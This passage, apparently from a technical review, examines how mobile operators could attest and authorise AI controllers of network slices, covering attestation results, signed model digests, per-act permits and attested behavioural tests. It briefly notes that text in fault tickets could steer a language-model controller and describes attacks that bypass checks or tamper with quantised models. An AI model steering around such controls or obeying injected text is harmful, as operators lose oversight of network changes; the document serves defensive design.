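Two of the claims are optional additions for mobile networks. The training region lists countries, and the allowed slice types use categories from 3GPP, the body that standardises mobile networks, such as eMBB for mobile broadband and URLLC for reliable low-latency traffic. The customer on slice-17 has a latency target, so its slice might be URLLC. Permission for that type would also cover other customers' URLLC slices, so the operator would need a finer rule to keep the controller off them.

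Messous and colleagues take their telecom use case from ETSI's work on Experiential Networked Intelligence, which concerns AI in network management. In ETSI's architecture, an "Execution Agent" generates instructions for configuring network slices. They argue that the agent should prove it runs an approved model, trained on data that complies with European privacy law, and has permission for the slice types concerned. This is their own proposal, and nothing in the profile indicates that ETSI requires such proof.

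The draft profile cites one ETSI document, the Group Report *Architectural Framework for ENI in 6G* (2025), and two 3GPP technical reports. One is a 2023 study of security and privacy for AI services in 5G, and the other is version 0.0.0, from April 2025, of a study of security for AI support in the core network. Such reports inform standards work but do not set requirements for equipment. The profile cites no O-RAN specification and does not map its claims to rApps, xApps or the E2 interface. An operator that wanted to apply the rule based on this draft would have to write those details into its contracts with suppliers.

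### From Evidence to a decision on slice-17

The radio node should not have to interpret firmware logs from every processor maker. "Attestation Results for Secure Interactions" (AR4SI), an IETF working-group draft by Voit and colleagues, gives Verifiers a common vocabulary for their conclusions. It defines eight trustworthiness claims. For each claim, the Verifier can report a whole number from −128 to 127, which falls into one of four tiers. "Affirming" means that the Verifier affirms this aspect of the Attester's trustworthiness, "warning" means that it reports a reason for caution, and "contraindicated" means that it reports the Attester as untrustworthy in this respect. "None" means that it makes no assertion, perhaps because the Evidence was insufficient or contained something it could not evaluate.

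| AR4SI claim | What an affirming value asserts | What it leaves open for slice-17 |
|---|---|---|
| instance-identity | The Verifier recognises this particular environment and does not know of a compromise | Whether it may control slice-17 |
| hardware | The processor and firmware are genuine and supported | Attacks that nobody has disclosed |
| executables | The server has loaded only approved programs, files or other objects | Whether they make good decisions |
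| configuration | The settings are approved or expose no known vulnerability | Whether they suit tonight's traffic |
| file-system | The examined directories contain only approved files | Directories the Verifier did not examine |
| runtime-opaque | The operating system and other programs cannot read the controller's memory | Whether the controller misuses its own data |
| storage-opaque | Keys that never leave the hardware encrypt all stored secrets | Whether a secret leaked before storage |
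| sourced-data | All essential inputs come from sources that passed their own appraisal | Whether their readings are accurate |

None of the eight claims is about an AI model. The nearest fit is executables, which covers programs as well as files and objects loaded into memory. Values of 2 and 3 are both affirming, but 2 means that the server has loaded only approved items during and after start-up, while 3 covers only approved programs loaded during start-up. A result of 3 therefore does not cover traffic-optimizer-v5 if the agent loads it after start-up.

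In a hypothetical appraisal of ai-ran-controller-7, the Verifier sends a nonce, and the server returns a token with nested entries for the platform, TEE, agent and model. The Verifier first follows the certificates from the platform's signing key to the processor maker and checks the signature. It then finds its nonce in the signed data, which confirms that the token is fresh. If the cryptographic check had failed, the Verifier would have stopped and reported 99, a contraindicated value that AR4SI reserves for this case.

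Next come the reference values. The model's SHA-256 digest matches the one that the supplier signed for version 5, and the agent's code and input policy match the operator's list. The Verifier recognises the server's key. The firmware is genuine, but its maker has published a security flaw and a newer release. The TEE encrypts the controller's memory, and the load and latency figures come from radio nodes that do not attest. The Verifier did not examine the file system or stored secrets. It signs an Attestation Result with these values:

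```
instance-identity  2    affirming
configuration      2    affirming
executables        2    affirming
runtime-opaque     2    affirming
hardware          32    warning
sourced-data      32    warning
```

It also includes the model's name and the server's public key, because the eight claims alone would not show that version 5 passed. AR4SI leaves the detailed format for such identities to other documents. A related IETF draft defines EAR, an extensible signed message that contains the eight claims.

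The radio network team now applies its own policy, which requires affirming values for identity, configuration, executables and memory protection. Requiring them for all eight claims would exclude this controller and probably most others, at least until radio nodes attest. The team tolerates the known firmware flaw for two weeks and accepts unattested radio data, but it limits how often the controller may send requests. AR4SI mentions rate limits as one action a Relying Party can take besides allowing or denying a connection. The radio node admits the controller, and the controller's request for 12% more capacity can go ahead.

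Admission by measured identity has to require an affirming result for the software. A policy that refused only contraindicated controllers would admit one running an intruder's model that the Verifier had never seen, because AR4SI's value for unrecognised objects in memory is 33, which is only a warning. The contraindicated value, 96, is for objects that the Verifier has positive grounds to reject.

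The Attestation Result can still go stale before it expires, so Voit and colleagues propose combining the passport and background-check patterns. The server obtains a signed Attestation Result in advance. When the controller makes a request, the radio node supplies its own nonce, and the server's trusted hardware signs that nonce together with the Verifier's signature and a small amount of new Evidence. The node then checks locally that the server is still in the state the Verifier approved. This avoids contacting the outside Verifier, but the node has to know what unchanged Evidence looks like, and the nonce has to reach the server first.

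### Who approves the digests

A match is only as reliable as the list of reference values, and frequent model updates make that list hard to keep current. If a supplier installs version 6 at 02:00 but the Verifier doesn't receive the new digest until 06:00, the enforcement point refuses a legitimate controller for four hours.

Signed manifests can avoid most of that delay. The IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts* includes CoRIM, a format for reference values and endorsements, which are signed statements about an Attester's properties. Another draft, CoSERV, lets a Verifier query suppliers for both. The supplier would sign and publish the manifest for version 6 before installing the model. The Verifier would accept both versions during the changeover, then stop accepting version 5.

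This settles delivery but leaves open whose approval counts. If the operator's Verifier accepts every digest that the supplier signs, updates proceed without delay, but a match shows only that the supplier released the model. It no longer shows that the operator tested it, which was the best reason for checking the measurement. The rule would still stop an intruder's model or a corrupted file, but not a bad release from the supplier.

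The operator can also keep its own list. CoRIM allows device owners, as well as manufacturers and distributors, to provide reference values, so the operator could test each release and sign the digests of only those that pass. Testing would delay new models. If it takes two weeks and the supplier releases a model every week, the newest approved model is always at least two releases behind. A sensible compromise might be to accept the supplier's signature for an rApp that only explains faults and require the operator's own test for one that moves capacity. The IETF working group's charter puts formats for appraisal policy out of scope, so each operator will have to make and encode this choice itself.

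Withdrawing a version needs as much care as approving one. The supplier's signature on the version 4 manifest remains mathematically valid after engineers find a fault in that version, so a Verifier that checks only the signature would let someone roll the controller back to it. The Verifier also needs an expiry date or a current list of withdrawn versions. Models that keep learning while they run are harder to handle, because the supplier cannot sign a digest of the new weights before they exist. Under the strict rule, such a model would have to stop learning between approvals, or the operator would have to approve the learning process and give up exact matching of the weights.

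When a controller has components from several suppliers, the delegated appraisal described above lets each supplier maintain the information about its own component, so the operator does not need one Verifier that can appraise every processor, TEE and model. However, every specialist service must be available when an appraisal takes place, and the operator has to decide which service may appraise which component. Without that restriction, an error in a model catalogue could lead to the approval of another supplier's software.

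On hardware that can attest, suppliers have to disclose only the digest of their weights, so they would have a weak case for objecting that the weights are trade secrets. Compression is a bigger complication. To run a model on a smaller machine, suppliers often quantise it, storing each weight with fewer bits. The compressed file has a new digest, and an attacker could alter the model during compression. Sharif cites research in which attacks on quantised models succeeded 88.7% of the time while passing standard security checks.

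Sharif's lifecycle record covers this step. The supplier signs the digests of the original and compressed weights, names the tool that converted them, and lists the size of the rounding errors in each layer. A Verifier can reject a file with unusually large errors. Small errors are weaker evidence of safety, because limiting how far the weights moved does not limit how much the model's decisions changed. Sharif hashes the weights in a fixed order, or layer by layer for large models, while Messous and colleagues' profile recommends hashing the saved file. The same model would have different digests under the two schemes, so the supplier would need to sign both.

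The final record in Sharif's chain before the model goes into use ties the deployed weights to a key that signs the model's outputs, which would let an operator connect the 12% request to a particular deployment. The provider uses a long-lived root key to certify model-signing keys that last for months, and replaces the output-signing keys at least monthly. Someone who stole the root key could forge the entire chain.

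The rule is hardest to apply to models behind a cloud interface. If the controller calls another company's model, the TEE around the controller cannot hash the weights because it has no access to them. In this case, Messous and colleagues allow the token to give only a model name, which the Verifier matches with an endorsement from the provider, so the model's identity is asserted rather than measured. Sharif's deployment record can include an attestation report from the provider's own hardware, which would restore a measurement if that hardware measured the weights. Without such a report, an operator applying the strict rule would have to refuse the controller. Making an exception would mean trusting the provider to run the model it names.

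## The case for authorising each act

Once the radio node has admitted ai-ran-controller-7, the server's measurements stay the same whether the controller requests 12% more capacity or 40%, for slice-17 or for another customer's slice. An approved model can make errors on an unfamiliar traffic pattern or use a faulty load report. It can also make a sensible proposal that reaches the radio node after the network has changed. On this second view, each act should need a separate decision, with a clean attestation as only one input.

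Das makes the fullest case for authorising each act in the mobile-network draft and its companion. After authentication, Das wants the enforcement point to also decide: "may this exact network act become effective now?"

### From attestation to act

The companion draft sets out the argument as a timeline from T0 to T6. The right-hand column applies it to slice-17.

| Time | Event in Das's timeline | Possible slice-17 equivalent |
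|---|---|---|
| T0 | Attestation of the workload's environment | The Verifier approves the server running traffic-optimizer-v5 |
| T1 | The Relying Party accepts the Attestation Result | The radio node admits the controller |
| T2 | The workload processes external data | The model reads new load and latency figures |
| T3 | The model generates act A | It proposes 12% more capacity for slice-17 |
| T4 | The external context changes | An accident brings a surge of emergency calls to the same cell |
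| T5 | The model generates act B | It proposes extending the allocation |
| T6 | An operation reaches the system it would change | A request arrives at the radio node |

Attesting the server again at T6 would add little. The model's inputs and the network had changed since T0, but the software had not, so the evidence would contain a new nonce and the same measurements. How old attestation evidence may be is a separate problem, and solving it would not give the radio node any information about the emergency calls.

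The step at T2 matters most for controllers that contain a language model. If such a controller reads fault tickets or alarm messages, someone who can write text in them may be able to steer it without changing a measured file. Das gives untrusted input and changing prompts as two reasons to separate a computed output from an authorised operation.

An operator who prefers admission by identity could reply that testing should have covered bad inputs and sudden surges. It can cover many of them, but testers cannot know the state of a particular cell at T6, which the enforcement point can at least look up.

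### The validator's check

Das's design has two checks. The validator, which Das calls the Protected Enforcement Domain, carries out the first. The validator could be a service inside a TEE, a hardware security module or a protected network function.

Before the radio node changes anything, the controller sends its request, net-39f8820b, to the validator. The validator checks the request's form and nonce, confirms that the named enforcement point is authorised, and compares several counters in the request with their current values. The policy counter is at 42 and the revocation counter is at 7. If the operator withdraws a permission, the revocation counter moves to 8, and the validator refuses requests that still carry a 7. It also checks the purpose, the jurisdiction and the scope, here slice-17 and the customer tenant-A. An operator that required attestation would add the Attestation Result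 to these conditions.

The sample request describes the change by its type, its duration and a digest of its parameters, so it does not include the 12% figure. A validator that received only this request could approve the digest but could not tell 12% from 40%. To enforce a capacity limit, it would also have to receive the parameters, hash them, and confirm that the result matched the digest.

If the request passes, the validator must commit a protected record of its decision before it releases a permit, or in the same step. The record can be a signature, a hash or an entry in an append-only log. Das allows an external ledger but does not require one. Ordinary audit logs record changes after they happen, so a crash before the entry is written can leave a change with no record. In Das's sequence, a crash after the record is committed but before the permit is released leaves a record with no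 permit, which is harmless.

The sample permit, nfa-7f51ca, can be used once within four seconds, from 17:50:01 to 17:50:05. Like the companion's permit, it covers one request at one enforcement point, here ran-finality-sink-04. It also records the network's state when the validator made its decision, with a topology counter of 993 and a configuration counter of 771.

### The enforcement point's check

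The enforcement point, which Das calls the Finality Sink, performs the second check and must not rely on the validator's earlier approval alone. It checks the permit's signature, request digest, intended enforcement point, expiry time, nonce and scope, and compares the permit's counters with their current values.

If everything matches, the enforcement point marks the permit as used and allows the change in one indivisible step. In the example, this happens at 17:50:02. If these were separate steps, two copies of the permit that arrived together could both pass before either was marked as used, and slice-17 might receive the extra capacity twice. A backup enforcement point with the same identity would need to share the list of used permits. Das warns that separate local lists are unsafe when several gateways can apply the same change.

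Das tests the design on paper against an attacker who controls a legitimately admitted xApp. Changing 12% to 40% after approval would fail the digest check. Reusing the permit would fail because the enforcement point had already marked it as used, and sending it to another radio node would fail because the permit names the first one. If the attacker held a permit until the operator revoked the xApp, the enforcement point would refuse it only if it had received the new revocation counter.

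Das calls the permit "non-bearer", meaning that possession alone should not be enough to use it. The companion's minimal profile does not ensure this. Its permit names the workload, but none of the gateway's eight required checks establishes that this workload is the one presenting it. A thief with both the permit and the matching request could submit them before the workload does. The damage would be small, because the thief could cause only the approved change, once, at the intended gateway. Requiring the sender to sign with an attested key would prevent this, and Das suggests such a key elsewhere in the draft.

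The four-second limit applies to starting the change. Once the allocation begins, it runs for 120 seconds, and neither check would end it early if the emergency calls came at second 30. The operator would need a separate rule for that, perhaps one that lets the scheduler reclaim the blocks.

### When the configuration changes

Suppose someone changes the network's configuration just after the validator approves the 12%. The configuration counter moves from 771 to 772. When the permit arrives, its signature is still valid and its slice and enforcement point still match, but it refers to configuration 771. The enforcement point refuses the change with the error `EF_NETWORK_STATE_MISMATCH`, marks the refusal as retryable, and directs the controller back to the validator.

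A conventional "allow" from a policy server would not stop this request, because it does not record the state on which the server based its decision. The mismatch means that nobody has assessed the request against the current configuration, not that the extra capacity has become harmful. The missing assessment is reason enough to ask again when doing so takes little effort.

How often this happens depends on what the counter covers, and Das's example does not specify which changes advance it. If unrelated changes occur at random at an average rate of λ per second, and t seconds pass between the two checks, the chance that a permit is still usable is

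P = e<sup>−λt</sup>

In the example, the delay t is about one second. At one change per second, only 37% of permits would remain valid after that delay, compared with 99.9% after a delay of one millisecond. A single counter for a busy region could therefore cause controllers to be repeatedly approved and then refused, especially if each successful allocation also advanced the counter. Separate counters for each cell or slice would reduce the problem, but they could miss a change in a neighbouring cell that affects slice-17.

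The counters also omit some relevant conditions, such as congestion. The validator's sample decision records congestion as "NORMAL", but the permit does not, and the sample query at the enforcement point returns only the topology and configuration counters. A surge in emergency calls changes the load without necessarily changing the configuration. Unless the operator adds a current load check, the request at T6 could pass even though the reason for approving it no longer held.

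### Latency and pre-approved limits

Das measured both checks together in a local software test using Ed25519, a common signature algorithm.

| Measure | Time |
|---|---|
| Mean | 0.683 ms |
| Median | 0.632 ms |
| 95th percentile | 0.866 ms |
| 99th percentile | 1.195 ms |

Das proposes a 99th-percentile latency target of about 1 ms for near-real-time control and acknowledges that the result misses it. The test was also synthetic and excluded network transport, E2 interface processing, real protected hardware, competition for the processor and the load of a working network, all of which could add time.

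The measured latency of 1.195 ms is 12% of a 10-millisecond xApp loop, excluding the time the request takes to cross the network. Even ten times that latency would hardly matter for a slow rApp. The test measured only latency on a small setup, so it does not show how many cells one validator could serve. Das makes the same point and proposes spreading validators across regions, sites or individual radio nodes.

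The messages are also large. The request, the permit and the enforcement point's query together take about 3,568 bytes in compact JSON. The signature and the three 32-byte digests at the core of the scheme take only 160 bytes, so a binary format could remove much of the excess.

For faster control, Das proposes that the validator approve a set of limits once and the radio node check each scheduling decision against them locally, so both checks would not have to run for every decision. The limits could include the cell and slice, the maximum extra share of resource blocks, the permitted beams, the largest change in transmission power and an expiry time. A decision outside these limits would not take effect until the validator had assessed it. Das's target for the local check is tens of microseconds or less, which nobody has yet demonstrated.

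The slice-17 permit already works somewhat like this. It authorises the larger share, and the scheduler decides in each 5G scheduling slot which users receive the blocks. A slot lasts at most one millisecond, so 120 seconds contain at least 120,000 slots.

Wider limits bring the scheme closer to admission by identity, because the operator relies more on knowing which model is running. Suppose the operator lets the controller vary slice-17's extra share between 0% and 15% for ten minutes. A faulty model could swing between those two values every few milliseconds and disrupt other customers without breaking a limit. The operator could cap the rate of change, but it cannot anticipate every bad sequence of individually acceptable decisions. Inside the limits, safety depends on the controller, so the operator needs the model's measured identity as well as the limits.

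Pre-approved limits also help when a validator fails. Das requires the system to fail closed, so a timeout never counts as approval. No controller could obtain a new permit during an outage, but existing limits could remain in force until they expired, provided local checks still passed. This is tolerable for routine optimisation but more troubling for an emergency-services slice, one of Das's examples. Das has not yet defined special rules for emergency services, lawful interception or an operator's manual override, and the scheme does not protect any route that skips the checks for these purposes.

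### Relying Parties, access tokens and workload identities

Das accepts that a Relying Party, one of the roles in RFC 9334, can already authorise individual operations under its own policy, and allows it to act as the validator, the enforcement point or both.

Das's reply concerns the link between the decision and the change. Suppose a policy server acts as the Relying Party and approves the 12% request, but the xApp then requests 40% from the radio node over its existing connection. RFC 9334 does not define a way to link the server's approval to the request that the node receives. Das's permit links the two through the digest.

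Access tokens are a harder case. OAuth, a widely used standard for delegated access, lets a server issue a token for a particular scope and period. An ordinary token might let ai-ran-controller-7 change slice allocations for an hour, and anyone who stole it could usually do the same. The mobile-network draft contrasts its permit with such tokens, but an OAuth server could issue a token for one act, valid for four seconds and tied to 12% on slice-17.

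In the companion draft, Das accepts that such a token could validly implement part of the scheme if the receiving system checks it against the exact operation. Beyond that, Das claims only that the change must be technically impossible without that check, whatever the credential's format. This requirement is sensible, but it is less new than the comparison in the mobile-network draft suggests.

Das answers the objection about workload identity in a similar way. WIMSE, an IETF working group, develops credentials that identify software services across systems. Such a credential can establish that a request came from ai-ran-controller-7, but that service may be allowed to read a cell's load and not to change its capacity. According to Das, the WIMSE architecture itself distinguishes authenticating a workload from authorising an action.

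Das also acknowledges an individual draft for WIMSE that describes a signed authorisation for the exact bytes of an AI agent's request, issued before the agent sends it. Das concludes that hashing a request and approving it in advance do not by themselves make execution finality novel. The WIMSE authorisation could serve as the permit in Das's scheme if the enforcement point refused to act without it.

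For slice-17, the case for two separate checks depends on where the operator keeps its policy. If the radio node has the customer's limits, the current configuration and a recent Attestation Result, it can make the decision and apply the change itself, so a separate permit would add little. If the limits depend on contracts and customer data in a central system, the node probably can't hold all of that. A central validator can apply the policy instead, and the node can check the parts that may have changed since. Das accepts both arrangements and concedes that ordinary validation at the destination may be enough for some systems.

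### Joining attestation to records of actions

Other work uses attestation to support a record of what an AI agent did. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (Sokolov, 2026) starts from the action evidence package, a signed, append-only record of an agent's action, its authorisation and its outcome. Sokolov points out that the agent's own software writes this record, so an altered controller could produce a false account with a valid signature.

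Sokolov therefore ties each record to a report from a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip with extend-only registers like those in the measurement chain for slice-17. The chip signs the register values together with a small amount of data supplied by software, which in Sokolov's design is the digest of the recorded outcome and a new nonce from the checking party. A reviewer can then use the record and the policy to judge the action "authorised", "unauthorised" or "indeterminate", and the signed measurements to judge the platform "attested", "contested" or "expired".

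Sokolov tested four cases on an emulated TPM. With the approved measurements and a fresh nonce, the result was "attested". When Sokolov changed the register representing the model, the signature remained valid but the result was "contested". Replaying the first report against a new nonce gave "expired". Finally, Sokolov attached a forged outcome to the genuine report, and the check failed because the signed data no longer matched.

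The results show that the protocol can distinguish these cases, but they are not evidence about real hardware. The model's measurement was a made-up digest, the action record was synthetic, and a simplified program replaced a full Verifier. Every test used an authorised action, so the experiment covered three of the nine possible pairs of verdicts.

The TPM also signs whatever outcome digest the software gives it. For slice-17, a valid report would tie a recorded increase of 12% to a server with the approved measurements at about that time. If a bug caused the controller to record 12% after requesting 40%, the TPM would sign the digest of an incorrect record. Sokolov adds that a reviewer may be unable to reproduce the output of a model that makes random choices. The record can still tie a particular output to the platform, but it cannot show that the same input would always produce that output.

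A record helps engineers investigate a bad allocation, whereas Das's permit is meant to prevent one. Das draws this distinction in response to an Internet-Draft that also combines action records with attestation. Das proposes using both a permit and a record. The enforcement point would check the permit, apply the change and leave an auditable record.

In a mobile network, the enforcement point is a better source for that record than the xApp because it handles the change and is outside the xApp's control. In the slice-17 example, its response gives the time it used the permit and an ID for the change, net-effect-4481. Morrow and Sogomonian (2026), in *Execution Outcome Attestation for AI Agents and Automated Systems*, propose an "execution receipt" for verifying that a claimed action took place and what its outcome was.

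### Broad policies and unprotected paths

Neither of Das's checks can detect a bad decision that the policy permits. If the operator lets the controller add up to 50% to any slice, a harmful request for 40% will pass both. A harmful request can also pass if an intruder changes the limit in the policy source, because the validator cannot independently check the new limit. Das states that validation does not establish that a model's reasoning is correct. Authorising each act can therefore guard against wrong decisions only where the operator can write rules that exclude them. A rule such as "no more than 15% for slice-17" is easy to write, but "only when the extra capacity will help" is much harder and may need a second model or a simulation of the network.

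The checks also protect only the routes that pass through them. An engineer might be able to change slice-17's share through the radio node's management interface, and an rApp might achieve nearly the same result by changing a policy over A1. Das requires implementers to consider every route that can produce the protected change, and concedes that a compromised xApp with access to an unprotected administrative or older interface would bypass the scheme. Finding all these routes in equipment from several suppliers may take more work than adding the permit.

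Splitting the work between a validator and an enforcement point limits some failures. If an intruder alters a permit after the validator signs it, the enforcement point will detect the alteration. But an intruder with the validator's signing key and control of its policy inputs can create valid permits for harmful acts, and a compromised enforcement point can apply any change without a permit.

Control of the signing keys is therefore important, and Das describes it as one of the main unresolved questions for production. Das prefers that the operator control the root key and certify separate keys for regional validators, distinct from the keys that secure network connections. This is preferable to letting a supplier's validator approve requests from the same supplier's xApp, because one stolen key or careless release process could then undermine both.

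### The standing of the drafts

Das wrote both drafts alone and identifies as an independent inventor. Both drafts are informational. In the mobile-network draft, Das names the IETF's Network Management Operations group as the most suitable one for the work but does not ask any group to adopt it. The companion lists six related drafts that apply the same idea to other fields. One is Das (2026), *Secure and Privacy-Preserving AI Interoperability under Article 6(7)*, which the IETF's document tracker lists as an individual submission with no publication stream.

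Das has published code for both designs. The companion's implementation passes eleven automated tests, including one that checks that it refuses a reused permit, but its "payment" is an entry in a local database. Das writes that the mobile-network tests show only that the code behaves as intended in the cases tested, and recommends formal modelling of the protocol. No hardware implementation exists yet.

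Patents could also affect adoption. The mobile-network draft lists six pending international applications associated with some of its concepts and sets no licensing terms. The companion cites a published application covering the broader architecture. A supplier would probably want to know the licensing terms before building the scheme into a radio node, particularly if a narrow access token and a check at the node would meet the same need.

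## The case for attesting behaviour as well as identity

Neither a measured identity nor a limit on each act lets the operator tell a helpful 12% from a harmful 12%. The operator still has to infer from past tests how the model will behave tonight. On a third view, attestation should shorten this inference by covering behaviour directly. The signed evidence might include a list of what the controller can do, its score on a test, or a report on whether its recent actions stayed within its assigned job.

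The operator wants a controller that keeps slice-17 within its latency target without starving other customers. If traffic-optimizer-v6 or a rival's product could do that, it would serve as well as traffic-optimizer-v5, but a rule based only on measurements would refuse both until somebody updated the approved list.

Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) argue in *AI Identity* that a credential showing what an agent is cannot guarantee what it will do, because the same weights can give different outputs for the same input. This reason applies best to controllers built on language models. A small capacity optimiser may always give the same output for the same load figures, but those figures change constantly and nobody has tested it on all of them, so a credential cannot guarantee its behaviour either.

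### Semantic and property-based attestation

Haldar, Chandra and Franz made this case in *Semantic Remote Attestation* (2004). They observed that ordinary attestation certifies which program is running, but the party relying on it wants to know whether the program obeys a security policy and has to take the vendor's word for that. They also argued that lists of approved programs become unmanageable when users can install patches in any combination.

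Their solution was a trusted virtual machine, a layer of software that runs other programs and can inspect them, as the Java virtual machine does. A conventional hash certifies everything up to and including the virtual machine, which then checks the programs it runs and signs the results.

In one example, a file-sharing network, the remote party sent the virtual machine a small checker that watched outgoing messages to confirm that each computer announced its own address and offered only files it had. Exchanging 5,000 messages took between 9.5 and 10.2 seconds with or without the checker. In the other example, a project that shared out the search for large prime numbers, the server sent test programs to measure each computer's speed and arithmetic accuracy, and the virtual machine returned the attested results. The prototype had no trusted hardware, so its chain of certificates began in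 the operating system.

An operator could use a similar checker on ai-ran-controller-7's server to confirm that every outgoing request names slice-17 and asks for no more than 15%. The virtual machine's other technique, analysing a program before it runs, would help less. Java code has declared types and a class structure that an analyser can follow, whereas a file of weights is a long list of numbers. The analysis could cover the code around the model but would reveal little about why the model chose 12%.

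*Property-based Attestation for Computing Platforms*, by Sadeghi and Stüble, and *Property Attestation*, by Poritz, Schunter and colleagues at IBM (2004), took a different approach. *Property Attestation* proposed certifying a machine's security properties, such as the absence of particular vulnerabilities, without telling the Verifier which software provides them. In slice-17, a go-between called a verification proxy would collect signed measurements from the controller's server and work out which software they represent. It would then look up certificates linking that software to properties and send the radio node a signed list of only the properties.

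Property-based attestation still relies on hashes, but the radio node's policy doesn't have to list them. *Property-based Remote Attestation* (Bechtold, 2005) describes this approach as translating properties into platform configurations and back, in contrast to the semantic approach. Somebody must therefore evaluate each build before the proxy can report anything about it. The benefit is that when the supplier releases version 6, a certifier issues a new certificate and the radio node can keep enforcing the same policy. A competing supplier can qualify in the same way.

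### Signed claims of capability

The simplest current way to attest behaviour is a signed list of what an agent can do. *Capability Attestation Extensions for the Entity Attestation Token (EAT)* (Huang, 2025) proposed eight claims for the IETF's attestation token. One describes capabilities such as planning methods and tool use, and another lists policy constraints. Others cover a model fingerprint, endorsements by a registry or certifying authority, and a "dynamic proof", which could be the response to a challenge or the result of an outside check. Huang submitted the draft individually in June 2025, and it expired that December without a second version. The draft miscites the token standard as RFC 9248 instead of RFC 9711.

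For ai-ran-controller-7, the capability claim might state that the controller can calculate slice allocations, and the constraint claim that it handles only slice-17. The supplier would sign both, and an industry registry might endorse them. The radio node could use these claims to refuse requests that don't fit them, such as a request for 12% more capacity from a controller certified only to explain faults. However, the node should not treat a capability as permission, because a controller that can allocate capacity on slice-17 can usually do so on every other slice.

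One objection is that a capability claim is only as reliable as its issuer. Huang's draft allows quite weak claims. The model fingerprint may be a hash or just an identifier, and the endorser's signature may cover "the claims or schema". A signature over the schema shows that the capability list has the right format, but a radio node should not accept it as evidence that the contents are true. The draft's sample endorsement has the type "capability-schema".

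Defenders can accept the point about issuers and still reply that the operator chooses which issuers to trust, and for which claims. Poritz and colleagues give the Verifier a trust policy. Under such a policy, the Verifier might trust a software distributor to say which files belong to a product but not to certify that the product is secure. The operator could likewise accept the supplier's word on which tools version 5 uses, but require an independent laboratory to certify that version's effect on neighbouring slices.

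An issuer can also test an agent before signing its credential. In *AgentDID* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a framework for checking the identity and current state of AI agents, the issuer sends trial queries to each tool the agent claims to have and runs standard benchmarks. The credential lists the benchmark's name and version, the score, and a link to the full report. Anyone who relies on it must still trust that the issuer ran the tests honestly and on the same model the supplier later installed.

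### Attested tests

Trusted hardware can make most of that belief unnecessary. *Laminator* (2024) used a TEE to sign a statement linking a model to its accuracy on a test dataset. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to a supplier and an auditor who don't trust each other. For example, the supplier of traffic-optimizer-v5 may refuse to share its weights, and the operator may refuse to share its recorded busy-hour traffic because the supplier could train the next version on it and make the test worthless.

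In this design, a TEE starts from a published software image and creates a fresh key pair. Both parties check its attestation, then encrypt their material so that only this TEE can read it. Inside, the operator's test code runs the model in a sandbox and produces one overall result. The TEE signs a statement of roughly this form and publishes it in a public log:

signed( H(model), H(test code), H(test data), result )

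When ai-ran-controller-7 later requests capacity, the Verifier finds the model's hash in the server's Evidence and looks up the statement with the same hash. It can then report to the radio node that the running model met the latency target in, say, 99% of test intervals. The node's policy would require a minimum score on a named test. The operator also has to specify the approved test code and data, or a supplier could attest to a perfect score on an easy test of its own. In *PAL\*M* (2026), which applies property attestation to large generative models, the Verifier also gets its reference values from a trusted party.

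Schnabl and colleagues assume some attackers can intercept and alter network traffic, and others have physical or privileged access to the machine and might copy its memory or roll the machine back to an earlier state. They exclude denial of service, which matters because a supplier that controls the host could block a poor result from reaching the log and run the test again. Everyone must also trust the hardware's maker. Repeating a test on several makers' hardware would let each party choose which attestation to believe, but one broken TEE could then leak the weights or the test data.

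The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B, a mid-sized language model, on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, using 500 prompts for each of three benchmarks. Schnabl and colleagues compressed the model's weights to 4 bits each to fit it into memory. The accuracy figures come from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Set-up | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 cores, compressed model | $5.80 | 1.84 | 51.4% |
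| Ordinary processor, 4 cores, compressed model | $2.61 | 2.04 | 52.6% |
| Ordinary processor, 8 cores, compressed model | $3.01 | 3.54 | 48.6% |
| Graphics processor, uncompressed model | $0.12 | 202 | 58.9% |

Schnabl and colleagues report that the enclave costs 21.7 times as much as a graphics processor, but the ratio calculated from their prices is about 48. The 21.7 figure matches the ordinary four-core processor. They expect graphics processors with TEE support to reduce the overhead to as little as five times, but have not yet tested this. The cost may matter little for slice-17, because the operator runs the test once per release and a capacity optimiser is probably far smaller than an 8-billion-parameter language model.

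The same compressed model scored 51.4%, 52.6% and 48.6% for accuracy in three runs. The scores varied mostly because the model makes random choices when it generates text. With a pass mark of 50%, it would have passed twice and failed once. A signed score therefore needs a stated margin of error, and the log should record every attempt.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) can compress a model and attest that the smaller version came from the original. The attestation doesn't show that the two versions make the same decisions, so it would be safer for the operator to test the version that will run than to test the compressed model and deploy the original.

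### What a test score can support

A test covers only the inputs tested, and some arithmetic shows how much this limits it. Suppose a controller passes n independent test cases without a failure. With 95% confidence, its failure rate p on similar cases is then at most

p = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup> ≈ 3/n

After 500 clean cases, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.6%. If a controller sends 720 requests a day, one every two minutes, up to about four of them could be bad decisions. Ruling out more than one bad decision a month would take roughly 65,000 clean cases. These estimates assume that live traffic resembles the test data, which it would not during a stadium concert or after a neighbouring cell fails.

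Defenders reply that the operator can at least state the remaining risk as a number. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) describes behavioural contracts that an agent satisfies by complying with at least a stated probability. It also notes that formal methods, which establish properties by mathematical proof, can check the limits around an agent without listing everything the agent might do. A few lines of code that reduce any proposal above 15% to 15% are simple enough to prove correct for every possible output of traffic-optimizer-v5. Testing is then needed only to measure how well the model behaves below the cap.

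An attested test can also reveal problems that a larger test would miss. If the supplier submits one model and installs another, or misreports the score, the hashes or the signature will not match. Ordinary mix-ups are probably more common than fraud, and Schnabl and colleagues say their system would prevent errors such as accidentally deploying the wrong version.

### Checking the current state

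A past score doesn't show whether the controller is working now. AgentDID adds two checks at the time of interaction. The first, a readiness probe, is a small task with fresh inputs and a deadline. In the example, the agent must summarise a text, look up the date and compute the text's SHA-256 hash, using specified tools for the last two. A correct answer within the deadline shows that the agent is online, follows instructions and can reach its tools.

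The second check compares the two parties' records of the conversation so far. Each party hashes its record, and the agent signs its hash and sends it to the other party. If the hashes differ, one side has lost or changed part of its record. For slice-17, this could reveal that a restart had wiped an earlier instruction to protect the emergency-services slice.

The operator could adapt the probe by sending ai-ran-controller-7 made-up load figures for a cell and checking that the answer falls within a known good range. The enforcement point would accept capacity requests only from a controller that had recently passed this check. This would detect a frozen model, a missing tool or an overloaded server.

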